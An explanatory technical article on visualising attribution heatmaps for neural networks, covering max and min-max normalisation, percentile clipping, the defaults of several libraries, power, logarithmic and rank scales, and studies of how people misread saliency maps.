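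Agreement between methods is not conclusive either, because they can share the same weakness. Attention weights and gradient times input both give extreme scores to the first token of a text, which often has no meaning of its own. The token does affect the computation, though. When Barbero and colleagues removed it from the input to Gemma 7B, attention spread more evenly, and changing a single word then altered the representations of the other tokens much more. Readers can leave the first token out of a heatmap if they only want to know which words led to an answer, but they need to keep it if they are studying how the model works.

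## Is a compressed map unfaithful, or an accurate picture of uneven scores?

Max normalisation keeps every ratio between scores. In the 100-pixel map with an outlier of 100, the outlier is 25 times as strong as an object pixel in both the raw scores and the heatmap. On this view, the nearly black heatmap is an accurate picture of very uneven scores, and brightening the object would exaggerate its importance.

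But a viewer who sees one white pixel on a black background may well conclude that no other pixel mattered. That conclusion is wrong if the scores are contributions that can be added together, as in integrated gradients. In this map they sum to 226, and the outlier accounts for less than half of that.

| Pixels | Score of each | Share of total | Max normalisation | Clipped at 4, then max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
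| 90 background | 1 | 40% | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 9 object | 4 | 16% | 0.04 | 1 |
| 1 outlier | 100 | 44% | 1 | 1 |

The max-normalised heatmap compares any two pixels accurately but is misleading about groups of pixels. The object's pixels contributed 36 in total, more than a third as much as the outlier, yet they look black. Clipping at 4 makes every pixel visible, but the outlier then looks no stronger than a single object pixel. The objection that the dark map hides the object's total is weaker for plain gradients, because they measure sensitivity and don't add up to the output.

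The ratios are also exact only within one map. *CHiQPM* (2025), which describes an image classifier built from interpretable features, notes that dividing a map by its maximum makes it fill the whole colour range even when the feature responds weakly. It therefore multiplies each normalised map by the feature's activation divided by its average activation in images where it is active, capped at 1. The map of a feature at a quarter of its average activation then peaks at 0.25.

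Min-max normalisation cannot be defended as an accurate picture of uneven scores unless the smallest score is zero, because it moves the zero point and changes the ratios between scores. In the 100-pixel map, it sets every background pixel to 0, although the background holds 40% of the total attribution. A colour bar labelled with the original scores would let a careful reader undo the shift, but a reader who takes black to mean "no influence" would still be wrong.

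The distortion is small when the smallest score is close to zero. In maps of absolute values, such as those of Nishankar and colleagues, at least one of the 50,176 scores is usually near zero. A coarse grid of 49 cells is less likely to contain a score that low.

### Proportionality and coverage

Sundararajan and colleagues (2019) proposed two criteria that correspond to the two sides of this argument. The first is proportionality, which they call graphical integrity after a principle of the data-graphics writer Edward Tufte. It requires a feature with twice the attribution to appear twice as bright, and it was already standard in data graphics. The second is coverage, which requires a large fraction of the important features to be visible. They introduced it because of their measurements of real attribution maps.

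They computed integrated gradients for the fireboat photograph from a black baseline, kept the positive scores, and scaled them so that the largest became 255. The heatmap highlighted water jets on the left of the picture, but not the jets on the right or the structure of the boat. A second picture, showing only the 500 strongest pixels, looked much the same, though those pixels held 7.7% of the total attribution.

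The pattern held across 63 images and three methods: integrated gradients, gradient times input, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network. In a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, about 150,000 pixels (14%) held 80% of the total attribution, but only about 500 (0.05%) stood out in the plain display. The scores are uneven, but the plain display makes them look far more uneven than they are.

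For the fireboat, Sundararajan and colleagues also ranked the positive pixels from strongest to weakest and found the one at which the running total of scores reached 75%. The largest score was about 25 times that pixel's score. If the largest score is displayed at level 255, that pixel appears at about level 10, which they considered indistinguishable from black. Clipping the scores at the 99th percentile reduced the ratio from 25 to 5 and raised the pixel to about level 50, which is visible. It also removed the differences among the top 1% of pixels, so a pixel at the cut-off looked as strong as one with five times its score.

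Coverage depends heavily on what a viewer can see. In the unclipped map, the 500 pixels that stand out hold 7.7% of the attribution, but a viewer who could tell level 10 from black would see 75%, about ten times as much. A coverage figure therefore needs a stated visibility threshold. The count of 150,000 pixels holding 80% of the attribution is firmer evidence, because it depends only on the scores.

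A medical example makes a stronger case for coverage. A network correctly identified severe diabetic eye disease in a photograph of a retina. The plain heatmap left out many small bleeds and bulges in the blood vessels, especially at the lower right. The clipped version showed them, and it also highlighted a notch in the image unrelated to the disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to use the notch as a clue because one make of camera had taken many of the photographs of certain disease types. A display with low coverage could hide such a flaw from developers.

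*Expresso-AI* (2026), which explains video models for diagnosing depression, uses a related rule. It uses a cumulative sum to set the colour range so that 98% of the attributions fall inside it and the other 2% are treated as outliers. This stops a few extreme scores from setting the scale, but it does not guarantee that 98% of the attributions are visible, because a score within the range can still be too dark to see.

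### When more coverage misleads

People look for features such as a boat or a lesion, but the measurements count pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they used pixels as stand-ins because features are harder to analyse. A heatmap could show 80% of the attribution and still miss a lesion that covers few pixels. A heatmap could also show only 10% and still reveal every feature, if each one contains a few bright pixels.

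The signs of the scores also affect coverage. Sundararajan and colleagues found that positive and negative scores often sit on either side of the same edge. If two such pixels score +5 and −4, they contribute 1 on net but count as 9 in a coverage figure based on absolute values. Sundararajan's team therefore advises showing experts both signs at first and hiding the negative scores if they turn out to be mostly redundant.

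Using coverage to judge a map also assumes that all the attribution is worth seeing. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) found that integrated gradients pick up noise from irrelevant pixels with large gradients along the straight path from the baseline to the picture. Raising coverage makes that noise visible too. When Sundararajan and colleagues showed doctors both versions of the retina heatmaps, the clipped ones more often highlighted features the doctors considered irrelevant.

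Brightening a map reveals more background with some attribution methods than with others. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) compared several methods on photographs with outlined objects. Its own method, Reveal-IG, kept most of the attribution inside the outlines, while SmoothGrad and two others spread it into the surroundings. Brightening a Reveal-IG map therefore mainly reveals more of the object, but brightening a map from those three also reveals grass and sky. The brighter background may still be correct, because a network can use the background to recognise an object.

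The clearest counterexample is a network that decides by a single pixel. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained such networks in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, a study of how to make pictures useless for unauthorised training. For each of ten classes, they chose one position and one colour and changed that pixel in every training picture of the class. A network trained on these pictures classified 99.97% of them correctly, but only 15.48% when the pixel was left unaltered, where guessing would give 10%. When Wu and colleagues added the altered pixels to other pictures, the network predicted the pixel's class in 72.43% of cases, compared with 9.82% for a network trained on normal pictures.

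For most of these pictures, a black heatmap with one white pixel would be the right explanation. The pictures measure 32 by 32 pixels, so clipping at the 99th percentile would give about ten pixels the top colour, and the one that decides the output would no longer stand out.

If the attribution method works well, the coverage criterion does not require clipping in this case. If the deciding pixel holds 90% of the attribution, a heatmap that shows only this pixel has 90% coverage. The criterion is misleading when the method gives the pixel 8% and scatters the other 92% as noise. The heatmap then has about the same coverage as the plain fireboat display, but the attribution it hides is only noise. A researcher cannot tell these two cases apart from the scores alone, and has to change pixels and watch the output, with the precautions that artefact tests need.

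### Can a score twice as large look twice as bright?

Pixels with values proportional to the scores may not look proportionally bright, because people do not perceive twice the light as twice as bright. The way a standard screen converts pixel levels to light partly makes up for this. The table compares the displayed score with the light that a grey pixel gives off and with its lightness under a common model of human vision, in which black is 0 and white is 100.

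| Displayed score | Light, compared with white | Predicted lightness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 53 |
| 0.2 | 3.3% | 21 |
| 0.04 | 0.3% | 3 |

The perceived brightness of a grey heatmap on such a screen is therefore roughly proportional to the scores, although the emitted light is not. If a programmer made the light proportional instead, a score of 0.5 would have a predicted lightness of 76 and look too strong. These predictions apply to a plain grey patch under standard viewing conditions. Neighbouring colours, room lighting or a photograph underneath can change how bright a pixel looks.

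Many heatmaps use colour rather than shades of grey. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) describes rainbow colour maps as the current norm for saliency maps, despite some controversy. In its maps, dark blue marks unimportant areas and red marks the most important ones. Red is not obviously "twice" green, so a viewer needs a scale to read ratios from the colours.

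Visibility is also a poor test of coverage when a map uses rainbow colours. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) warns that unimportant regions remain visible under jet, a common rainbow colour map, and can attract attention. In a compressed map, pixels with small scores and pixels with a score of zero are both visible, but they look the same dark blue. Coverage should therefore count only pixels that look different from those with a score of zero.

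### Failures of the method, the display and the reader

A heatmap can leave people with a false belief about a model for three reasons. The attribution method may misrepresent the model, the display may misrepresent the scores, or the reader may misread an accurate display. A new colour scale can fix the display and sometimes make misreading less likely, but it cannot fix the attribution method.

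The plain gradient of the fireboat is an example of a method failure. It accounted for almost none of the class score. The inventors of integrated gradients reported on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog that it also highlighted seemingly irrelevant pixels below a bridge. They thought the network was probably not at fault, because its prediction was correct.

Integrated gradients can miss important features too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows that, with a black baseline, the method gives the black parts of a killer whale a score of zero. Another example in the article is a hypothetical patient with a blood sugar level of zero, which would be fatal. If the baseline is also zero, blood sugar gets a score of zero, even if it is the reason the model predicts danger. Clipping the other scores does not make these features visible, because their own scores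 remain zero.

Researchers can mistake a flaw in how a map is displayed for a flaw in the attribution method. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that networks with random weights produced explanations similar to those of trained networks. That would be strong evidence against the methods, since a network with random weights has learned nothing. In a reply, *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) repeated the test for integrated gradients on handwritten digits and traced the similarity to how the first team had processed the scores.

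Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and with a black baseline they score zero whatever the network does. Adebayo's team had also taken absolute values, which merged positive and negative scores. Including the black pixels and taking absolute values together pushed the rank correlation to nearly 1, the value for two maps that order their pixels identically. The correlation fell to about 0.4 when Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, and to 0 when they kept the signs instead. In heatmaps with signs, parts of a figure 8 switched from positive to negative as the weights became random.

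Even these improved heatmaps mapped their smallest score to 0 and their largest to 255, which, as Sundararajan and Taly noted, "destroys the magnitude information". They printed the sum of the scores below each heatmap because it approached zero as the weights became random. Their reply covers one method and one simple dataset, and they did not claim to have shown that integrated gradients are trustworthy. Adebayo and colleagues said that their later paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, addressed the objections.

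Readers can misread a saliency map even when it displays the scores accurately. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) gave the words of 150 sentences random scores and showed them as shades of red. Fifty people gave 7,500 ratings of how important a given word had been to the model. Because the scores were random, the researchers could separate the effect of the colour from that of the word. Colour had by far the strongest effect, but ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, and a word's rating depended on how its colour ranked within the sentence.

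Participants also seemed to treat a very pale word as if it had no score. One gave a word the lowest rating and wrote that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name". Viewers of a compressed map may make the same mistake about most of its pixels.

A max-normalised map with an outlier therefore falls between a display failure and a reader failure. The display is accurate in that its stored values are proportional to the scores, but hardly anyone can tell level 3 from black. Changing the display is more practical than expecting readers to see the difference. If readers take brightness as the amount of influence, min-max normalisation is clearly a display failure when the smallest score is far from zero.

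Changing the display can reduce some of readers' mistakes too. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the shades of red with bar charts, word length no longer influenced the ratings. But a display can also make a map more persuasive without making it more accurate. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked 90 people whether Grad-CAM maps matched the object in a picture. People agreed more readily that a map matched when its values were close to just two levels, high and low. Strong clipping pushes values towards two levels, so it may make people more likely to agree with a map even though the underlying scores are the same.

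Poor performance by readers does not show which of the three failures caused it. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) asked 455 people to judge from heatmaps whether a classifier's prediction was correct. They were right 51.4% of the time, barely above chance, although their average confidence was 73%. Accuracy was about the same with all three colour maps tested. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not show whether the heatmaps misdescribed the classifier or people misread them.

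## How does percentile clipping work, and where should the cut-off go?

To clip a map at a percentile, a programmer chooses a percentage $p$, often 99, and the program finds the map's $p$-th percentile, $c$, which becomes the cut-off. For a map without negative scores, clipping followed by max normalisation gives

$$d_i = \frac{\min(s_i, c)}{c}$$

For a signed map, the program takes the percentile of the absolute values and applies the same limit on both sides of zero:

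$$d_i = \frac{\max(-c, \min(s_i, c))}{c}$$

Clipping the scores to plus or minus the cut-off and then dividing by it puts them between −1 and 1, and zero keeps its neutral colour. The cut-off is a percentile of the absolute values, so that large negative scores count towards it. If 90 pixels score 1 and ten score −4, the 99th percentile of the signed scores is 1, so the two groups are displayed as 1 and −1 and look equally strong. The 99th percentile of the absolute values is 4, so they are displayed as 0.25 and −1.

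A programmer can also add a lower cut-off $b$ to remove faint background from an unsigned map:

$$d_i = \frac{\min(\max(s_i, b), c) - b}{c - b}$$

Every score at or below $b$ becomes 0. Like min-max normalisation, this moves the zero point, so ratios between scores change. Some programs instead set scores below $b$ to zero without shifting the rest, which keeps the ratios between the remaining scores but creates a jump at $b$. With $b = 1$ and $c = 5$, the formula turns scores of 0.9 and 1.1 into 0 and 0.025. The other version turns them into 0 and 0.22, so two nearly equal scores look clearly different. In their 2019 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues describe the lower cut-off for their retina heatmaps both ways, once as raising low scores to the cut-off and once as setting them to zero.

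### The 100-pixel map after clipping

A percentile often falls between two scores, so software has to interpolate. By default, NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, sorts the scores and goes $p$ percent of the way along the sorted list. For 100 scores and $p = 99$, that is 98.01 of the 99 steps from first to last, or one hundredth of the way from the 99th score to the 100th. In the map with 90 background pixels, nine object pixels and an outlier of 100, those two scores are 4 and 100, so the cut-off is 4 + 0.01 × 96 = 4.96.

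| Pixels | Score | Min-max, unclipped | Min-max, clipped | Max, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 background | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 9 object | 4 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 1 outlier | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Clipping reduces the range from 99 to 3.96, so the gap between background and object after min-max normalisation is 25 times as large. On a scale from 0 to 255, the object is now at level 193 instead of 8.

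Clipping removes every difference between scores above the cut-off. After clipping and max normalisation, the outlier looks about 1.2 times as strong as an object pixel, although its original score is 25 times as high. Clipping also lowers the sum of the scores from 226 to 131, which removes 42% of the total attribution from the map. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, clipping at the 99th percentile gives the top colour to about 500 pixels, and a viewer cannot tell a score just above the cut-off from one a thousand times higher. Max normalisation still keeps all scores below the cut-off in proportion.

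In a map this small, interpolation also makes the cut-off depend on the outlier's size. If the outlier scored 10,000 instead of 100, the 99th percentile would be about 104, and the object would fall back to 0.03. The 98th percentile is 4 however large the outlier is.

### Where the 99th percentile comes from

Clipping at the 99th percentile became a convention after 2017. In March of that year, the inventors of integrated gradients named no percentile in their post on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog and referred readers to their code for details of the display. In June, Smilkov and colleagues found the 99th percentile "to be sufficient" for capping extreme gradients and cited the integrated gradients paper as a precedent. They judged their maps by eye and reported no comparison with the 98th or the 99.9th percentile. The cut-off worked on their pictures, but nobody had measured whether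 it was the best choice.

Smilkov and colleagues also noted that earlier researchers had used pixels with very high gradients to make adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to fool a classifier. An outlier in a gradient map can therefore mark a spot where the model is easy to fool. Clipping makes the object easier to see but hides information from anyone looking for these weak spots.

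Two years later, Sundararajan and colleagues justified clipping by its effect on coverage. They used the 99th percentile for the fireboat and the 95th for the retina photographs, where they also added a lower cut-off at the 30th. In a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, clipping at the 95th percentile gives the top colour to about 52,000 pixels, compared with about 10,000 at the 99th. After testing the retina heatmaps on doctors, they concluded that their settings were probably too aggressive and suggested a slider so users could adjust the coverage.

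Researchers also use the 99th percentile to summarise scores without drawing a heatmap. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (Siegel, Cole and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on brain scans from about 45,000 people. In one test, a network estimated a person's age. The researchers scored each brain region by the 99th percentile of the attribution scores inside it, then compared the highest-ranked regions with 17 known markers of ageing.

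Ranking the regions by their largest score, rather than their 99th percentile, could have let one extreme voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) put a region at the top. Large regions would also have been more likely to contain such a voxel. At the scans' resolution of 1 mm, a region of 4 cubic centimetres has 4,000 voxels, and its 99th percentile does not depend on how large the 39 highest scores are.

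### What current software does by default

Many users never change the default cut-off, and the defaults differ widely. SHAP, a library that uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the inputs, clips very little. A copy of its image-plot code on Snyk's website ends the colour scale at plus and minus the 99.9th percentile of the absolute values. In a single 224 by 224 map, about 50 pixels lie beyond that limit. If the plot explains several classes for one picture, the code pools their scores, so all the clipped pixels can lie in the map for one class. SHAP's documentation lists no setting for the percentile, so a user who wants a lower one has to edit the code or clip the scores beforehand.

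The *Saliency Library* from PAIR, a research group at Google, has a greyscale function for unsigned maps and a diverging function for signed ones. Both clip at a percentile that the user can set, but the greyscale function adds the absolute values of the colour channels, while the diverging function adds the signed values. A pixel can therefore be an outlier in one map but not the other. The greyscale function in histox, a library for microscope images of tissue, has the same design and clips at the 99th percentile by default.

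signxai, a library from 2025, follows the formula for signed maps given above and also uses the 99th percentile. DIANNA, another current library, does not clip unless the user supplies limits. Its default colour map covers the full range of scores.

Captum's default setting of 2 means 2% of the total attribution, not 2% of the pixels. The code sorts the absolute scores from smallest to largest and adds them up until the running total reaches 98% of the sum. The score at that point becomes the cut-off. Captum then divides all the scores by the cut-off and clips the results to between −1 and 1.

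The table applies each default to the 100-pixel map, treated as a single map with one channel.

| Library | Default cut-off | Value in the example | Object score divided by cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| histox | 99th percentile | 4.96 | 0.81 |
| signxai | 99th percentile of absolute values | 4.96 | 0.81 |
| SHAP | 99.9th percentile of absolute values | 90.5 | 0.04 |
| Captum | 98% of the total attribution | 100 | 0.04 |
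| DIANNA | None | 100 | 0.04 |

The small map exaggerates these differences. In a map of 50,176 pixels with 90% background at 1, 10% object at 4 and one outlier of 100, every default except DIANNA's would put the cut-off at 4.

### Share of pixels or share of the total?

A cut-off at the 99th percentile limits the number of clipped pixels, but not their share of the total attribution. In the 100-pixel map, it clips only one pixel, but that pixel holds 44% of the total. Captum's rule instead limits the share to at most 2%, however many pixels are above the cut-off.

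This limit protects the strongest scores, but it also stops the rule from clipping a sufficiently large outlier. In the 100-pixel map, the scores other than the outlier add up to 56% of the total. The running total reaches 98% only at the outlier itself, so the cut-off is 100 and the rule clips nothing. A user would have to raise the setting from 2 to about 45 to lower the cut-off to 4. In general, Captum's default clips nothing whenever one pixel holds more than 2% of the total.

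In a map of 50,176 pixels, a pixel needs about 1,000 times the average score to reach that share, so the problem is rarer. When it does happen, the map changes abruptly. In the large map described above, an outlier of 1,300 makes up slightly less than 2% of the total, so the cut-off is 4 and the object appears at full strength. An outlier of 1,400 makes up slightly more than 2%, so the cut-off jumps to 1,400 and the object turns black. The 99th percentile is 4 in both cases.

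In most maps with a long tail of strong scores, the total-share rule also clips fewer pixels. In the fireboat map, the 500 strongest pixels held 7.7% of the total, so the top 2% of the total came from at most about 130 pixels.

Setting the cut-off by a share of the total attribution works better for comparing the strongest pixels, though that share means little for plain gradients, which don't add up to the output. If the reader mainly wants to see where the weaker evidence lies, a share of pixels is the better choice.

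The two rules are easy to confuse because some code uses the name "percentile" for a setting that measures a share of the total attribution. Captum's internal function does this, as does the code in Nain (2020), *Model interpretability with Integrated Gradients*, an example for the machine learning library Keras. One heatmap in the Keras example uses an upper setting of 95 and a lower setting of 28. The lower setting removes the weakest pixels that together hold 28% of the attribution. In maps like those that Sundararajan and colleagues measured, where 14% of the pixels held 80% of the total, that would remove more than 86% of the pixels, whereas a cut-off at the true 28th percentile would remove 28%.

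Nain's code also caps every score at 1 when it selects the positive ones. This rarely matters for integrated gradients of a probability, whose scores are usually tiny, but it would set every score in the 100-pixel map to 1 before checking for outliers.

### Maps that are mostly zero

A percentile counts pixels that score zero like any others. This becomes a problem in integrated-gradients maps with a black baseline, where all black pixels score zero. The table shows what happens as a black border grows around the 100-pixel map.

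| Pixels in total | 99th percentile | Background, clipped | Object, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.96 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 11,000 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

The border adds no attribution, but it lowers the cut-off until the object looks the same as its background. If fewer than 1% of the pixels have a nonzero score, the 99th percentile is zero, and the formula divides by zero.

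Programs differ in how they handle a cut-off of zero. signxai returns the map without clipping or scaling it. Its default colour scale runs from −1 to 1, so scores of a few thousandths all look nearly white. If a programmer passes zero to Matplotlib as both ends of the scale, Matplotlib's normalisation function returns 0 for every pixel.

Captum's rule avoids the problem because zeros add nothing to the total. Its cut-off is zero only if every score selected for display is zero, in which case Captum issues a warning and draws an empty map. If the cut-off is below 0.00001, Captum also warns that the map may be misleading. This can be a false alarm because the cut-off depends on the units of the scores. For example, coding pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 would lower a gradient map's cut-off from 0.001 to about 0.000004, which would trigger the warning even though the pattern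 is the same.

Taking the percentile of only the nonzero scores also solves the problem, giving 4.96 in every row of the table. Even when the cut-off is well above zero, including or excluding the zeros affects how much a program clips. In a typical handwritten digit, nearly 80% of the pixels are black, so the top 1% of all pixels is about 5% of those with a nonzero score.

### Too many outliers, or too few cells

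If two of the 100 pixels score 100 instead of one, the 99th percentile is 100, and clipping changes nothing. With linear interpolation, the cut-off is independent of the $k$ largest of $N$ scores only if

$$p \le 100\left(1 - \frac{k}{N-1}\right)$$

| Map | Scores | Outliers | Highest suitable percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-pixel example | 100 | 1 | 98.9 |
| Grad-CAM, 7 by 7 | 49 | 1 | 97.9 |
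| Grad-CAM, 14 by 14 | 196 | 1 | 99.4 |
| Vision transformer, 16 by 16 patches | 256 | 6 | 97.6 |
| Pixel map, 224 by 224 | 50,176 | 100 | 99.8 |

The usual 99th percentile is too high for a 7 by 7 map, because each cell covers 2% of the picture. The cut-off then falls about halfway between the two highest scores. If these are 100 and 4, the cut-off is about 54, and the cell that scored 4 appears at 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 97th percentile would put the cut-off at or below 4.

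Enlarging the map before clipping doesn't help much. If the software copies each cell's score into a block of pixels, the outlier fills 2% of the enlarged map, so the 99th percentile is 100. Bilinear interpolation turns the outlier into a smooth peak, and the cut-off is about 57.

The row for vision transformers assumes that the six high-norm patches typical of the largest DINOv2 model also dominate the attention map. If so, a cut-off at the 99th percentile would fall among the outliers.

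A percentile rule always clips some scores, even in a map without outliers, but this does little harm. For example, if the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the 99th percentile is 0.99, and clipping there barely changes the map.

### Low outliers and saturated maps

An upper cut-off does not help when the outlier is low. If the outlier in the 100-pixel map is −100, the 99th percentile is 4, which is the largest score. Min-max normalisation still puts the background at 0.97 and the object at 1. A lower cut-off at the 1st percentile raises the outlier to −0.01, so the normalised background falls to 0.25 while the object stays at 1. Cells in class activation maps can be strongly negative, so a program that applies min-max normalisation to these maps also needs a lower cut-off.

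If the upper cut-off is too low, large parts of the map saturate, meaning they all get the top colour. In the original 100-pixel map, the 90th percentile is 1.3. Clipping there and then applying max normalisation raises the background to 0.77 and puts both the object and the outlier at 1. At the 80th percentile, the cut-off is 1 and every pixel gets the same colour. Clipping too low can therefore turn a map with many shades of relevance into a bright patch with a sharp edge that is not in the scores.

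No cut-off can correct an attribution method that highlights the wrong area. Siegel and colleagues trained networks on measurements that depended on a single brain region. They confirmed this dependence by deleting the region from the scans, which made the networks' predictions nearly useless. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, still highlighted wide areas outside the region. An upper cut-off leaves such areas in the map and may brighten them.

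### Choosing and reporting a cut-off

The loss from clipping is easy to measure, so a researcher can use the scores to decide whether a map needs clipping. The following procedure starts after the program combines the colour channels and before it enlarges the map.

1. Count the scores and the zeros. If most scores are zero, calculate percentiles from the nonzero ones.
2. Divide the largest absolute score by the 99th percentile of the absolute scores. The result shows how far the strongest pixels compress the rest. A ratio of 2 leaves a pixel at the 99th percentile halfway up the scale, and clipping is hardly necessary. A ratio of 20, as in the 100-pixel map, leaves it at level 13 of 255. In a coarse map, compare the few highest cells directly, because the 99th percentile may itself be extreme.
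3. Choose the highest percentile that excludes the outliers, using the formula for $k$ and $N$. If the map has low outliers and the program uses min-max normalisation, choose a lower cut-off in the same way.
4. Calculate what share of the total attribution the clipped pixels hold. If it is large, publish the unclipped map next to the clipped one, and change those pixels in the input to test whether the output depends on them.
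5. Draw the map again with a slightly higher and a slightly lower cut-off. If a region appears in only one version, do not base a conclusion on it.
6. Fix the rule before looking at the maps that will support a conclusion. Otherwise it is tempting to pick, for each picture, the cut-off that makes the expected object stand out.

The colour bar should show that some scores lie beyond its end. Matplotlib can give these scores their own colour, but only if the program does not clip them first. Matplotlib leaves clipping off by default because, according to its documentation, silent clipping "is likely to lead to surprises". A programmer can pass the original scores to the plotting function and set the cut-off as the upper limit of the colour scale.

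A change to the plotting code of Kwant, a physics simulation package, is a good example to follow. Weston's *improve heuristic for setting colormap limits* sets the ends of the colour scale at the 2nd and 98th percentiles, then extends them by 10% to include all the data if possible. A map without outliers may then need no clipping. If some values still lie outside the scale, the program issues a warning and draws the colour bar with a pointed end.

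The caption should give the type of rule, the percentage, the cut-off in original units, the largest score, the number of clipped pixels and their share of the total attribution. It should also say whether the percentile included zeros and whether several maps used the same cut-off. For the 100-pixel map, it could read: "Scores are clipped at 4.96, the 99th percentile of all scores in this map. The largest score is 100. One pixel, with 44% of the total attribution, lies above the cut-off."

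## What can be used besides a separate cut-off for each map?

Clipping gives every score above the cut-off the same colour. A curved scale instead compresses large scores, so they stay distinct while small ones become visible. Neither approach shows whether one map is stronger than another if the software scales each map separately. Comparing their strength requires a shared scale, which gives equal scores the same colour in every map.

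### Power and logarithmic scales

A power scale, also called gamma correction, divides each score by the largest score $M$ and raises the result to an exponent $\gamma$:

$$d_i = \left(\frac{s_i}{M}\right)^{\gamma}$$

An exponent of $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary max normalisation, and smaller exponents brighten the weak scores. The 100-pixel map has 90 background pixels at 1, nine object pixels at 4 and an outlier at 100. Taking the square root ($\gamma = 0.5$) raises the background from 0.01 to 0.10 and the object from 0.04 to 0.20. The object's brightness rises from level 10 to level 51 out of 255, and the outlier is still the brightest pixel. For signed maps, a program applies the formula to the absolute values and then restores the signs.

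The displayed strengths are no longer proportional to the scores. The object scores four times as much as the background but appears only twice as strong, and the outlier scores 25 times as much as the object but appears only five times as strong. In general, a ratio of $r$ becomes $r^{\gamma}$, so a reader who knows the exponent can work out the original ratios.

*FuseVis* (2020), a tool for inspecting networks that merge several images into one, uses power scales for its gradient maps because one pixel's gradient is much larger than its neighbours'. Users can set the exponent between 0.1 and 2. At 0.1, the background of the 100-pixel map would rise from 0.01 to 0.63 and the object to 0.72, while the outlier would stay at 1.

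Some programs combine a power scale with clipping. In *visualize_heatmap*, Hofmann (2023) documents a display function for models that analyse brain scans. By default, the function clips the map and uses an exponent of 0.2. The exponent can undo some of the benefit of clipping. Clipping the 100-pixel map at 4 puts the background at 0.25 and the object at 1, but an exponent of 0.2 then raises the background to 0.76.

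A logarithmic scale uses the formula

$$d_i = \frac{\log(1 + s_i/c)}{\log(1 + M/c)}$$

where $c$ is a constant in the same units as the scores. Scores well below $c$ stay almost in proportion. Well above $c$, each tenfold increase in the score adds about the same amount of brightness. With $c = 1$, the background becomes 0.15 and the object 0.35. The signed version is

$$d_i = \operatorname{sign}(s_i)\,\frac{\log(1 + |s_i|/c)}{\log(1 + \max_j |s_j|/c)}$$

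Using $\log(1 + s)$ sets $c$ to 1, which may not suit the units. If every score in the example were a thousand times smaller, the background would become 0.01 and the object 0.04, as under max normalisation. If every score were a thousand times larger, the two values would be 0.60 and 0.72. Integrated-gradients scores are often far below 0.001, so $\log(1 + s)$ leaves such a map as dark as before. Setting $c$ to the median of the nonzero absolute scores, which is 1 in the example, makes the result independent of the units.

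### Rank scales

A rank scale ignores the size of the scores and uses only their order. Each of the $N$ pixels gets the share of pixels that score no more than it does:

$$d_i = \frac{\text{number of pixels } j \text{ with } s_j \le s_i}{N}$$

The background becomes 0.90, the object 0.99 and the outlier 1. Histogram equalisation, a standard photo-editing tool, works the same way but usually starts from the 256 stored grey levels, so it cannot separate pixels that rounding has already given the same level.

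The result depends heavily on how the formula treats ties. If it counted only pixels with strictly lower scores, the background would be 0 instead of 0.90, and the object would be 0.90.

The table compares the scales and shows what happens to the object if the outlier scores 10,000 instead of 100.

| Scale | Background | Object | Object with an outlier of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max normalisation | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
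| Square root | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Logarithmic, $c = 1$ | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Rank | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Clipped at 4, then max | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

Power and logarithmic scales weaken the outlier's influence on the other pixels, while ranking the scores or clipping them at a cut-off below the outlier removes that influence. Clipping is the only one of these methods that keeps the scores below the cut-off in proportion, but also the only one that gives all the scores above it the same value.

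Rank scales can make noise look important. If the background scores ranged from 0.99 to 1.01 instead of all being 1, the rank scale would spread them from 0.01 to 0.90, so differences of at most 2% would take up most of the brightness range. The step from the brightest background pixel to the object would be only 0.09, although the object's score is four times as high. *Combined Approach for Image Segmentation* (2014) reports the same effect in photographs, where histogram equalisation makes noise in dark areas very noticeable.

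*Attention-based Clinical Note Summarization* (2021) used a related method to colour sentences in medical records. The attention scores varied too little to produce vivid colours, so the paper used a quantile transformation to spread them into a bell-shaped distribution while keeping their order. A doctor can see from the colours which sentence received the most attention, but not whether it received twice as much as the next one or 1% more.

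### Why separately scaled maps can't be compared

Suppose a second map has the same pattern as the 100-pixel map, but every score is a hundred times smaller: 0.01 for the background, 0.04 for the object and 1 for the outlier. Max normalisation turns both maps into 0.01, 0.04 and 1, so they look identical. Clipping each map at its own 98th percentile, 4 for the first and 0.04 for the second, doesn't help because both maps then become 0.25, 1 and 1.

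Multiplying every score in a map by a constant multiplies its maximum and percentiles by the same constant, so the constant cancels out when the scores are divided by any of them. Power and rank scales also remove the constant. A logarithmic scale with a fixed $c$ does make the original and multiplied maps look different, but the outlier has full brightness in both, so a reader still cannot tell which map is stronger.

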